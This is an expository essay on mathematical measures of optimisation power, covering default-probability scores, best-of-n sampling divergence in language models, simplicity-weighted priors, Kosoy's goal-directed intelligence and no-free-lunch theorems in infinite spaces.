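Active information and the score above blind search both compare an optimiser with draws spread evenly over the search space, so adding obviously bad points to the space still raises them. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, define the score without counting outcomes. They use the default distribution that Yudkowsky had allowed for in *Measuring Optimization Power* (the probabilities of outcomes without the optimiser) and set

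optimisation power = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good).

A score of 2 bits means that an outcome drawn from the default distribution is at least as good as the one achieved a quarter of the time. The count-based score is the special case in which the default makes every outcome equally probable.

Outcomes with zero default probability no longer affect the score. Suppose that, by default, someone presses one of the ten digit keys on Armstrong's number printer at random. The printer then prints 0 with probability 1/10, so an agent that prints 0 scores 3.3 bits, whether the printer can handle ten digits or twenty.

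A default distribution also solves the problem with continuous ranges, where the same propeller blade scored differently by length than by swept area. If 30% of the blades the workshop would otherwise have cut are at least as good as the chosen one, the choice scores 1.74 bits by either measure.

The formula fails if the optimiser achieves an outcome that has zero probability under the default, because the score is then infinite. A default for practical use should therefore give every achievable outcome a nonzero probability.

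The default probability of a result at least this good is a p-value, so the score is that p-value expressed in bits. The common 5% threshold corresponds to 4.3 bits. A result drawn from the default distribution scores b bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ.

The earlier results for very large spaces also hold for any default distribution that makes ties negligible. The best of m independent draws from the default scores H_m / ln 2 bits on average. This is now exact for every m because no finite space is involved.

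### Estimating the score from samples

Samples from the default are enough to estimate the score, even if nobody can write down the distribution. Suppose the workshop has records of 400 propellers that customers chose without advice, and 12 of them have at least as much thrust as the engineer's choice. The estimated default probability is 3%, which gives a score of 5.1 bits. The standard error is about 1.44 bits divided by the square root of the number of matches, which is 0.4 bits for 12 matches.

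If none of K samples matches the outcome, they still give a lower limit. Let p be the default probability of doing at least as well. All K samples fall short with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/K. With 95% confidence, the score is therefore at least

log₂(K / 3) bits.

A million samples without a match give a lower limit of 18.3 bits, and a billion give 28.3. These limits hold only if the samples are independent and the outcome was chosen without looking at them.

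The estimate does not use N, but certifying a score of b bits this way takes about 2ᵇ samples, or three times that for 95% confidence. At 95% confidence, certifying the score of the optimiser that found the best 40-bit string would take over three trillion random strings.

Engineers who estimate the chance of rare failures have the same difficulty, and one solution is to approach the rare event in stages. *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022) describes subset simulation, which nests the rare event inside a series of more probable ones and multiplies the conditional probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a 30-bit target could be split into ten stages of 3 bits, with one sample in eight passing each stage. A thousand samples per stage would make 10,000 in all.

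*Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) takes the idea to its limit. The method starts with one draw from the default and repeatedly replaces it with a new draw from the part of the default that beats it. The number of draws needed to reach a target of probability p follows a Poisson distribution with mean ln(1/p). For a 30-bit target the mean is about 21, compared with about a billion for plain sampling. The successive draws follow the same pattern as the new bests in the earlier calculation.

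It is difficult to draw only from outcomes that beat the current one. Practical methods usually make small random changes to a good outcome and keep those that stay above the current level. This works if good outcomes have good neighbours. Under no-free-lunch assumptions, the method has to find each improvement by blind search, and it again needs about 1/p draws in total.

The problem is severe for language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers tokens that a model produces on a random input with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which correspond to scores of about 30 and 17 bits. One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that this will probably fail if such inputs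 are hard to find.

Alternatively, the 2024 work fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the probability from that, so the score is only as reliable as the fitted distribution. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different samples, so that n samples yield n² artificial ones. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and according to the 2026 work, this can bias the estimate.

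### The equivalent number of draws

In 2012, a commenter on Armstrong's printer example proposed describing an optimiser by the number of random draws from the default distribution it is equivalent to. The proposal was to treat the outcome as the best of n draws and work out how likely each value of n is, given that outcome.

Let F be the default probability of doing worse than the outcome achieved. The best of n draws falls below any given level F with probability Fⁿ. Differentiating gives the density

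n Fⁿ⁻¹,

which is the Beta(n, 1) distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same expression for the factor by which best-of-n sampling changes the probability of a language model's answers. Read as a function of n, it is the likelihood the commenter wanted, and n need not be a whole number. The likelihood is highest at

n = −1 / ln F.

If only one default draw in 1,000 would do as well as the outcome, F is 0.999 and the estimate is 999.5 draws. If one in four would, the estimate is 3.5 draws. For rare outcomes, the estimate n is close to 1/p, so its base-2 logarithm is close to the optimisation power, and n adds no information to that score.

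The likelihood also shows how uncertain the estimate is. For the one-in-1,000 outcome, the 95% confidence interval runs from 25 draws to about 3,700, so one good result isn't enough to distinguish an optimiser equivalent to 100 draws from one equivalent to 1,000. Repeated runs narrow the interval, because the average of −ln F across runs approaches 1/n. After 25 runs, the standard error is about a fifth of the estimate.

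If the default gives the achieved outcome a substantial probability, the likelihood must account for ties. It becomes the probability that a single draw does no better than that outcome, raised to the power n, minus the probability that it does worse, raised to the power n. If the default picks one of ten digits at random and the agent prints 0, the best digit, the likelihood is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 10% for one draw, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. It keeps rising as n grows, so there is no best estimate of n. The agent scores 3.3 bits, but because no outcome is better than 0, the result puts no upper limit on how many draws the agent is equivalent to.

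The commenter also suggested describing a strong optimiser through a series of weaker ones. If optimiser B is exactly as good as the best of n draws from A, and C is exactly as good as the best of m draws from B, then C is as good as the best of nm draws from A, and the logarithms of n and m add. The commenter warned that this can fail when "best of n" only roughly describes each step.

### Work done from a starting point

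A writer using the name DragonGod proposed scoring the change from a starting state to a final state. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* calls this quantity work:

work = log₂ (probability of doing at least as well as the start / probability of doing at least as well as the end).

Work is the final state's optimisation power minus the starting state's. Moving from the fourth-best of eight propellers to the second-best takes 1 bit of work, and moving back takes −1 bit.

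Work can be independent of N even if all outcomes count equally. Suppose Armstrong's printer is set to print 7 and an agent changes this to 0. Eight outputs are at least as good as 7 and one is at least as good as 0, so the agent does 3 bits of work on both the ten-digit and the twenty-digit printer. The number of possible outputs cancels, as it did in comparisons between two optimisers sharing a space. Work does depend on N if the starting point changes with the space. An agent that changes the output from the largest printable number to 0 does 33.2 bits of work on the ten-digit printer and 66.4 on the twenty-digit one.

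DragonGod thinks Armstrong's objections seem to disappear if we call the quantity "work" and reserve "power" for work divided by time or another resource. The new name does answer complaints that the score ignores effort, but answering the printer objection requires a fixed starting point or a suitable distribution.

DragonGod accepts that the distribution matters and makes it part of the definition of the problem, along with the states and the objective functions, giving up on a measure of optimisation that is independent of these. The distribution can also include influences that someone wants to exclude from the score. For example, to measure what AI systems contribute to a project, one would use the probabilities of the results that human researchers would reach without those systems.

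### Least disturbance and an impossibility result

In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel returned to the search for a score that uses utilities, numbers that say how much better one outcome is than another. They listed the properties they wanted:

- The measure changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
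- Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- The score of a random mixture of two actions is the matching average of their scores.

They proved that the only kind of measure with all six properties is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and rescaled continuously. They had also wanted the measure to provide information that expected utility does not. The theorem doesn't strictly rule this out, since the rescaling could be subtle, but they took it as fairly strong evidence that one of the six properties must be dropped.

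The default-probability score lacks several of these properties. Suppose three outcomes are equally probable by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested replacing bits with the number of standard deviations of utility the optimiser gains over the default. This measure has all six properties wherever utility varies under the default, so it is one of the rescalings that the theorem allows. Outcomes that neither the default nor the optimiser ever produces don't affect it. It may be the most practical choice for someone who has utilities and doesn't need scores to add across tasks.

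Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, proposed dropping the last property on the list instead. His measure is the size of the smallest disturbance to the default that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the optimiser did, so changes that don't contribute to the goal don't add to the score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for each outcome, averaged using the first distribution's probabilities.

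The score depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a room left alone ends up tidy with probability 1/2,048, and a robot raises this to 99%. Tidy has utility 1 and untidy has utility 0. With the default first, as in the 2023 proposal, the score is 6.6 bits. With the default second, it is 10.8 bits. If the robot always succeeds, the first score is infinite and the second is 11 bits, the same as the default-probability score.

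The first version is also sensitive to outcomes that never happen. If we add a third outcome, a professionally redecorated room, with utility 1,000 and zero default probability, then a chance of redecoration of about one in 1,000 is enough to match the robot's expected utility. Adding that chance to the default disturbs it very little, so the 99% robot's score falls from 6.6 bits to less than 0.002, although it never redecorates anything. With the default second, the score stays at 10.8 bits, because moving any probability to an outcome that the default rules out counts as an infinite disturbance. With the default first, adding one very good outcome can ruin Garrabrant's measure as easily as adding a very bad one could ruin MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's earlier attempt.

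### Best-of-n sampling in language models

Language-model researchers put the default second in the divergence. Their default is the original model, which they can sample as often as they like. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures optimisation by the divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. If someone draws answers from the original model until one falls in an acceptable set, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the set's probability under that model, which is the default-probability score.

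For best-of-n sampling, the formula is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in natural units called nats, each worth 1.44 bits. It contains the number of draws but not the number of possible texts.

The derivation takes two steps. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer by nFⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log F. Under best-of-n sampling, log F has an average of −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is lower than the average default-probability score:

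| Number of draws | Divergence in bits | Average default-probability score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

A single draw from the default distribution leaves that distribution unchanged, so its divergence is zero, even though its score averages 1.44 bits by luck. Divergence therefore avoids Altair's complaint that an average result earns credit. But it counts changes that have nothing to do with quality. A model that began every answer with a different greeting would diverge from the original without improving. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* found large variations in answer length that the estimated divergence did not reflect, so equal divergences can correspond to quite different changes.

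Because of the logarithm, the number of draws that best-of-n sampling needs grows exponentially with the amount of optimisation. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before further training made the answers worse by the true objective. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 draws per answer to reach 10 nats.

For several years, researchers treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that it is an upper bound. The counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is better. The best of ten draws is almost certainly 1, and the exact divergence is 0.99 bits. The formula gives 2.02 bits, and its result keeps rising with n, but the true value cannot exceed 1 bit.

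*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that for the formula to be exact, each answer must have its own reward, there must be infinitely many possible answers, and the distribution of rewards must be continuous and strictly increasing. The proof starts with continuous random variables for which the formula is exact, then converts them into rewards and answers. If the conversion merges different values, the divergence can shrink but never grow. With finitely many answers, some values always merge, so the formula becomes an upper bound.

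The error is small if no answer is very probable. If δ is the largest probability that the original model gives any single answer, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For 100 draws and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.02 nats, compared with a divergence of 3.6 nats. δ is usually small enough for long answers to open questions, but may not be for short factual ones. In hand-picked tests on a version of Google's Gemma model, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws for prompts such as a request for the capital of France.

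So the number of possible texts can matter, but only through their probabilities. If the original model gave each of L texts probability 1/L, and their rewards all differed, the divergence would level off at log₂ L bits once n was well above L. In general, it levels off at minus log₂ of the best text's original probability, so adding texts that the model never writes would not change the limit.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an upper limit on the divergence that can be estimated from the draws alone. It applies to a softer method that picks among n draws at random, favouring those with higher rewards. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly the choice is spread. Averaged over many batches, the estimate is never below the true divergence, and it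 is at most log 2 nats (1 bit) above the divergence that the method approaches as n grows.

Standard best-of-n sampling is the limiting case in which only the highest reward counts. If c of the n draws tie for best, the estimate is log(n/c). For the model that outputs 0 or 1, ten draws give an average estimate of 1.08 bits, much closer to the true 0.99 than the old formula's 2.02. Repeated answers among the draws show that the model has few different answers to give, so nobody has to count the possible texts. If no draws tie, the estimate is log n, which is slightly worse than the old formula.

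Redrawing until an answer reaches the top 1/1,000 takes 1,000 draws on average and gives a divergence of 9.97 bits, while taking the best of 1,000 draws gives 8.52 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* concludes that redrawing raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, but that best-of-n sampling beats a single draw from the original model more often at a given divergence. At 8.52 bits, best-of-n sampling does so 99.90% of the time, compared with 99.86% for redrawing.

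Best-of-n sampling comes close to the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. Weighting answers exponentially by F, their rank under the default, achieves that maximum, and *BoNBoN Alignment* found that best-of-n sampling is always within one percentage point of it. The commenter who proposed the equivalent number of draws had suggested the same exponential weighting in 2012 as another way to describe an optimiser's strength, and noted that the two descriptions agree when n is large.

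### The dispute over choosing a default

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default "is the entire problem". Getting a taco takes more optimisation in a desert than in Berkeley, and a default distribution can express this by assigning tacos a lower probability in the desert. But setting that probability requires knowing how improbable tacos are there, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine.

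The workshop shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the engineer picks the second-best design before the catalogue gains its 72 obviously bad ones:

| Default | Score with 8 designs | Score with 80 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a design at random | 2 bits | 5.32 bits |
| Test three at random and keep the best | 0.64 bits | 3.76 bits |
| Use the previous engineer, who picks one of the best two half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
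| Always order the worst of the original eight | infinite | infinite |

The score is independent of the catalogue's size, N, only if the default distribution ignores the new designs. The formula lets the user choose such a default, but if the user chooses blind search, the score depends on N again.

Another participant replied that any measure meant to avoid a default will turn out to be equivalent to choosing one. That is true at least of the count, which treats every listed outcome as equally probable. If the list contains one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break, anything that prefers the first will get an enormous score for letting the world carry on as usual. The arbitrariness that critics object to therefore comes from the choice of what to count, not from the formula.

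Garrett Baker raised a different concern, that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who wrote an optimisation algorithm can predict where it will end up, so its success shouldn't surprise them, and by this measure it would no longer be an optimiser. The reply was that the default describes a world without the optimiser. If an observer thinks a room has a 1/2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it, even if the observer knows how the robot works. The score rises as the observer becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot.

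This answers the objection as Baker put it, but a finite score still depends on the observer's uncertainty about the room, even if not on their uncertainty about the robot. An observer who could predict the untouched room perfectly would give the robot an infinite score if the room was going to stay untidy, and zero if it was going to be tidy anyway.

The most convincing reply in the thread replaces beliefs with a controlled experiment, in which the experimenter sets up the same messy room twice and puts the robot in only one. Over many rooms, the default probability becomes a frequency that anyone can check. To certify 11 bits with 95% confidence, the experimenter would need about 6,000 rooms without the robot, none of which ended up tidy. Someone still has to choose which rooms to include and what can happen in the control rooms, such as whether a cleaner may come in. People can state these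 choices and argue about them on practical grounds, as they do in medical trials, but they have no comparable way to settle how many digits Armstrong's printer should have.

Small disagreements about the default also change the score only slightly. If two defaults give the target probabilities within a factor of two of each other, the scores differ by at most 1 bit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as probable as before. Replacing a default with the best of n draws from it therefore lowers a score by at most log₂ n bits.

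The objection is strongest where nobody can run the control. We can't observe an Earth without natural selection, for example, so the choice of default can decide the answer. Suppose the fittest possible sequence for Felsenstein and English's organism, which has 1,000 DNA letters, is one mutation away. If the default is a sequence drawn uniformly at random from all those of the same length, which is the kind of default Dembski's argument requires, reaching the fittest one scores 2,000 bits. If the default is one random mutation of the organism's own DNA, it scores 11.6 bits.

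## Scoring a search whose space has no fixed limit

Armstrong's printer had a finite number of possible outputs to divide by, whether it could handle ten digits or twenty. If it could print any whole number, there would be no total to divide by. Many searches have this problem, including Tyler's example of looking for the shortest program that does some job. The search space contains every possible program, and someone who starts with the short ones can't tell how many they will have to try until one works.

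Making all whole numbers equally probable doesn't help, because no such distribution exists. The probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1, but these would add up to infinity if each number had the same positive probability, and to zero if each had probability zero.

An alternative is to score the outcome among the first N numbers and see what happens as N grows. In the 2012 discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter imagined a search over all whole numbers, where larger is better and the searcher chooses a million. Only a million numbers are worse, so as N grows, the fraction at least as good approaches 1 and the score approaches zero. A trillion also scores zero, although the searcher much prefers it. If smaller numbers are better, only finitely many numbers are at least as good as any given choice, so the fraction approaches zero, and 0 and a trillion both score infinity.

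If infinitely many outcomes are good enough and infinitely many are not, the limit depends on the order in which outcomes are added to the space. Suppose the outcomes are the positive whole numbers and any even number is good enough. In the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4, ...), half the numbers are even, and success scores 1 bit. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ..., with two odd numbers before each even one, a third are even, and success scores 1.58 bits. Both orders include every number exactly once. Other orders give any score from zero to infinity.

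Even if we count numbers in their usual order, the score sometimes never settles on one value. Among the numbers up to 999, a ninth start with the digit 1, but among those up to 1,999, about five ninths do. The fraction keeps swinging between these values as the range grows, so the score for finding such a number keeps swinging between 0.85 and 3.17 bits.

### Giving shorter programs more weight

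A default distribution can cover an infinite space if it gives some outcomes more probability than others. In a comment on *A universal score for optimizers*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested a default that picks a program at random, with shorter programs more probable.

A fair coin toss determines each bit of the program, so any particular program of L bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. This lets the machine detect where a program ends and keeps the total probability from exceeding 1.

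If a program of L bits produces a given outcome or a better one, the default probability of doing at least as well as the given outcome is at least 2⁻ᴸ. The given outcome therefore scores at most L bits, however many other outcomes there are. Its score can be well below L, because every program that does at least as well adds to the default probability.

If programs are written in Python, for example, with 8 bits per character, an 8-bit end marker and no limit on memory, the program print(0) takes 72 bits. Armstrong's agent therefore scores at most 72 bits on a printer of any size. The count-based score would exceed 72 bits on a printer with 22 digits.

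When larger numbers are better, weighting by simplicity also replaces the score of zero with a more informative one. The table compares this weighting with two simpler defaults. One picks a number by tossing a coin and counting the heads before the first tail. The other tosses coins to decide how many binary digits the number will have (1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on), then tosses more coins to pick the digits. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

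| Default distribution | One million | One trillion | A googolplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads before the first tail | 1,000,000 bits | 10¹² bits | 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ bits |
| Random binary number | 19.9 bits | 39.8 bits | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |
| Random Python program | at most 96 bits | at most 104 bits | at most 144 bits |

The limits in the last row come from programs that print 9⁹, 9⁹⁹ and a tower of four nines. Each printed number is at least as large as the number at the top of its column. Under this default, larger numbers still score higher, but the score eventually grows extremely slowly because short programs can print enormous numbers.

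Kosoy proposed the weighting to fix a problem with the repeated game, in which the total score of an agent that picks 8 out of 10 every round keeps rising. The count-based score is about 603 bits after 1,000 rounds, and each further round adds about 0.6 bits. But a program that always picks 9 beats the agent in a game of any length. In Python, a loop that prints 9 forever takes 136 bits, so the agent's weighted score can never exceed 136 bits, which the count-based score passes after about 220 rounds.

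This limit applies to policies, which are rules that choose an action whenever the agent has to act. Kosoy recommends scoring policies instead of lists of actions unless the environment is deterministic, since a good agent may need to respond to what happens. If lists of actions were scored in the repeated game, a program for 1,000 rounds would have to print exactly 1,000 nines and stop, so it would have to specify the number 1,000. The limit would then rise with the number of rounds, though only about as fast as its logarithm.

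### The cost of weighting by simplicity

The score now depends on the programming language, but a standard result limits how much. *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) cites this result: for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same task differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task. This is because a program written in one language can run in the other with an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter takes c bits, the program's probability falls by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, so changing languages raises the score by at most c bits.

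An interpreter can take thousands of bits. That hardly matters to a score of a million bits but could completely change the score of Armstrong's agent. In a language where the single bit 0 is a complete program that prints the number 0, the agent scores at most 1 bit. In a language where every program that prints 0 must begin with the same thousand bits, it scores at least 1,000. So for small scores, choosing a language can be as arbitrary as choosing N. But once the language is fixed, adding bad outcomes cannot raise the score without limit.

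The score is also uncomputable. Calculating it exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce an outcome at least as good, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever finish. Running more and more programs and adding up the probabilities of those that succeed gives an estimate that falls towards the true score, but we can't generally tell how much further it has to fall. This makes a high score hard to certify, whereas samples from an ordinary default distribution can give a lower limit on the score.

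Running time doesn't count either. A program of a few thousand characters could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, although it would take far longer than the age of the universe. So no human or machine could score more than a few tens of thousands of bits at chess. This is another form of Tyler's objection about exhaustive search. Armstrong's answer, that a system's own limits already affect its score, doesn't help because the default includes that impractical program.

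### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Calculating the default-probability score requires knowing what the optimiser is trying to achieve. Kosoy wanted to judge from behaviour alone whether a policy has a goal, and how capable it is of pursuing that goal. Every policy is the best one for some goal and some set of beliefs, because one can always invent a goal that rewards exactly what the policy does, or beliefs on which doing anything else leads to disaster. Being the best policy in this sense is therefore not enough to show that a policy has a goal.

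Her solution is to charge for complicated goals and contrived beliefs. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that computes something. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a set of beliefs that gives simpler hypotheses about the environment more probability. The middle term is a version of the KL divergence that measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. It is infinite if ζ gives zero probability to something that ζ₀ allows, so dogmatic beliefs can't make a policy look intelligent.

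Suppose the shortest program that does as well as π takes 500 bits, the goal takes 100 and the beliefs take 50. Then g is at least 350 bits. If the goal rewards whatever π does, a short addition turns a program for the goal into a program for π, so the two programs are about the same length and g is about zero.

One reader thought this would happen with every goal, because such an addition can turn a reward function into a policy. Kosoy replied that it works only for the contrived goals. A simple goal can take a much longer program to pursue well.

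A program could still contain descriptions of the goal and the beliefs, plus an instruction to find the best policy for them. It would be only slightly longer than the descriptions, which seems to keep g small. Kosoy at first thought that avoiding this required penalising computing time. She then noticed that the Solomonoff prior, though made of computable hypotheses, is not itself computable, so no program can follow the instruction exactly. If no program can match a policy's expected utility, the policy must itself be uncomputable, g is infinite, and she calls the policy perfectly goal-directed.

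She has remarked that Yudkowsky's score with a universal prior (the simplicity weighting of the previous sections, applied to policies) is essentially this measure, once the goal and the beliefs are fixed. The two differ in that Yudkowsky's score adds up the probabilities of all programs that do at least as well, while Kosoy's formula uses only the shortest. If exactly sixteen programs did at least as well, each 30 bits long, their total probability would be 2⁻²⁶, so Yudkowsky's score would be 26 bits, while the shortest program would be 30 bits long.

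The term K(U) matters when comparing scores for different goals. Suppose one general method takes 300 bits and works equally well for any goal, but its program must also describe the goal. If no shorter program does as well, the method scores about 310 bits for a goal that takes 10 bits to describe and about 500 for one that takes 200. The difference comes only from describing the goals, so Kosoy recommends correcting for the complexity of the goal, which brings both scores back to about 300.

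One participant in that discussion doubted that the difference was spurious, because a program with one goal written into it can't serve another goal unless it is changed. The correction makes sense for measuring the method, but makes less sense for measuring what a particular finished program can do.

Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant. Kosoy contrasts this with the intelligence measure that Legg developed with Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. With a bad choice of language, the agent that maximises their measure may repeat one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to a terrible state it can never leave.

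Kosoy also has a version that penalises computation. It combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it, with a weight for each resource. Time enters through its logarithm, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the total as writing those n bits into the program. At a weight of 1 bit per doubling of time, a search through 10⁴⁰ chess positions adds only 133 bits. Treating such a search as hopeless would require a much higher weight.

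### No free lunch in infinite spaces

The original no-free-lunch theorem gives every objective function the same weight, which is impossible for an infinite list of functions. Streeter considers functions whose search spaces are finite but can be any size. No free lunch can still hold for such a collection if a function's probability depends only on its search space and its histogram. A uniform prior over a finite set of functions can be defended as making no assumptions, but Streeter points out that this defence is unavailable for an infinite set, and asks what else could justify probabilities of the required form.

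His result also requires a performance measure with an upper limit, so that its average is always finite. Optimisation power has no such limit when the size of the space varies. Suppose a catalogue has 4 designs with probability 1/2, 16 with probability 1/4, 256 with probability 1/8, and so on. If no designs tie, exhaustive search scores 2, 4 or 8 bits in these cases. Each possible size adds 1 bit to the expected score, so the expected score is infinite. Fixing the number of evaluations at m avoids this because the expected score then cannot exceed H_m / ln 2 bits.

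A single search space can also contain infinitely many points. Auger and Teytaud (2010), in *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms*, prove that the natural extension of the no-free-lunch theorem fails even when the points can be listed like the whole numbers. But they show that some non-trivial distributions still make all optimisers perform equally well.

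Suppose each design in an endless propeller catalogue has an independent random digit from 0 to 9 as its reading. The 1,000 possible traces of three tests are then equally likely, whichever designs the workshop chooses. The order of the catalogue doesn't affect the score either, as long as it is fixed without looking at the readings, because the share of 9s then approaches a tenth with probability 1. The expected score after three tests is 2.03 bits, the same as in a very large finite catalogue.

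Auger and Teytaud's main result is that the no-free-lunch theorem fails for continuous spaces, such as all blade lengths up to two metres. They also derive the best algorithm for a given distribution of functions and a fixed number of evaluations.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* gives two examples in which no free lunch holds in a continuous space. In one, the value at every point is an independent draw from the same distribution. In the other, the function has the same random value everywhere. Auger and Teytaud's assumptions exclude the constant function through a condition on medians, and the independent values by requiring the random function to be measurable, which roughly means that its averages over intervals are well defined.

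Independent values fail the measurability requirement because any interval, however short, contains infinitely many points. The average of N independent values varies less as N grows, so the average over each interval would not be random. A measurable function with independent values can therefore be random only on a set of points with zero total length.

Dropping independence doesn't help much. If no free lunch holds, the correlation between values must be the same for every pair of points, however far apart they are. If the function is measurable and its values have finite variance, that correlation must approach 1 as the distance shrinks. It must therefore be 1 for every pair, so any two points have equal values with probability 1. All blade lengths would then give the same thrust, leaving nothing to optimise.

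In *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, Vose (2015) objects that requiring functions to be measurable is artificial. He had already proved with Rowe and colleagues that no free lunch holds in spaces of any size if the set of functions is closed under permutation. A set of measurable functions can't be closed in this way unless each function is constant almost everywhere. For example, suppose a function is 1 for blades under a metre and 0 for longer ones. Some permutation of the points moves the 1s onto a set so scattered that it has no well-defined length, so the permuted function is no longer measurable.

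The two sides define no free lunch differently. The version by Rowe and colleagues contains no probabilities and compares the collections of traces that optimisers produce on a set of functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* gives an example where the two definitions disagree. Every point has the value 0 or 1 with equal probability, except one special point, which is 1 with probability 1/3. Every pattern of 0s and 1s is still possible, so the set of functions is closed under permutation. But an optimiser that starts at the special point is less likely to find a 1 on its first evaluation than one that starts elsewhere.

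An expected score needs the definition that uses probabilities, because two infinite collections can be paired one-to-one even when one is much less probable than the other. For example, the functions that begin with a 1 can be paired with those that begin with ten 0s, but if fair coin tosses determine each function's values, the probabilities of the two collections are 1/2 and 1/1,024.

Requiring measurability is also reasonable for a quantity such as thrust. A computer can store only finitely many blade lengths, so their thrusts could always be independent, but then blades a micrometre apart would have unrelated thrusts. If thrust varies smoothly, listing lengths by the micrometre instead of the millimetre multiplies N by 1,000 but hardly changes the fraction of blades at least as good as a given one, so the score hardly changes either.

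*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* leaves open whether no free lunch could hold in a measurable setting if only the best value found matters, as it does for optimisation power. We can adapt the correlation argument to show that it couldn't. For any level of thrust, we can record only whether each blade reaches it. The better of two blades falls short exactly when both do, so if the best value has the same distribution for every pair, the probability that both fall short is also the same for every pair. The pass-or-fail records then have the same correlation for every pair, and measurability again implies that this correlation is 1 unless all blades are certain to pass or certain to fail. Since this is true at every level, any two blades have equal thrust with probability 1. The argument doesn't require finite variance in thrust, because it uses only the pass-or-fail records.

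## Judging whether a class of problems meets the no-free-lunch conditions

When no free lunch holds, the expected score depends on the number of evaluations and, if the shares of good points stay fixed, hardly at all on the size of the search space, N. To rely on this result, someone must know that functions with the same histogram of objective values are equally probable in the problems they face. Igel defines a class of problems as a probability distribution over objective functions. Few people can write down that distribution for their own problems, but they may know enough about it to tell that the condition fails.

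### The rarity of closed sets

When all the functions that can occur in a class are equally probable, no free lunch holds if the set of those functions is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint counted how many sets are closed. A closed set contains either all the functions with a given histogram or none of them, so it is determined by which histograms it includes.

With four points and two values, there are sixteen functions and five histograms, one for each possible number of 1s. The five histograms give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets. The sixteen functions give 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets altogether, so about one set in 2,100 is closed.

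In general, N points and v values allow H = (N + v − 1)! / (N! (v − 1)!) histograms and vᴺ functions, and the fraction of non-empty sets that are closed is

(2ᴴ − 1) / (2^(vᴺ) − 1).

This fraction shrinks extremely fast. With eight points and two values, 511 of about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ sets are closed, a fraction of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. Igel and Toussaint put this fraction far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, perhaps because they read e⁻¹⁷¹ as a power of ten. The workshop's eight designs and ten possible readings give 24,310 histograms and 100 million functions, so the fraction of closed sets, written as a decimal, begins with about 30 million zeros.

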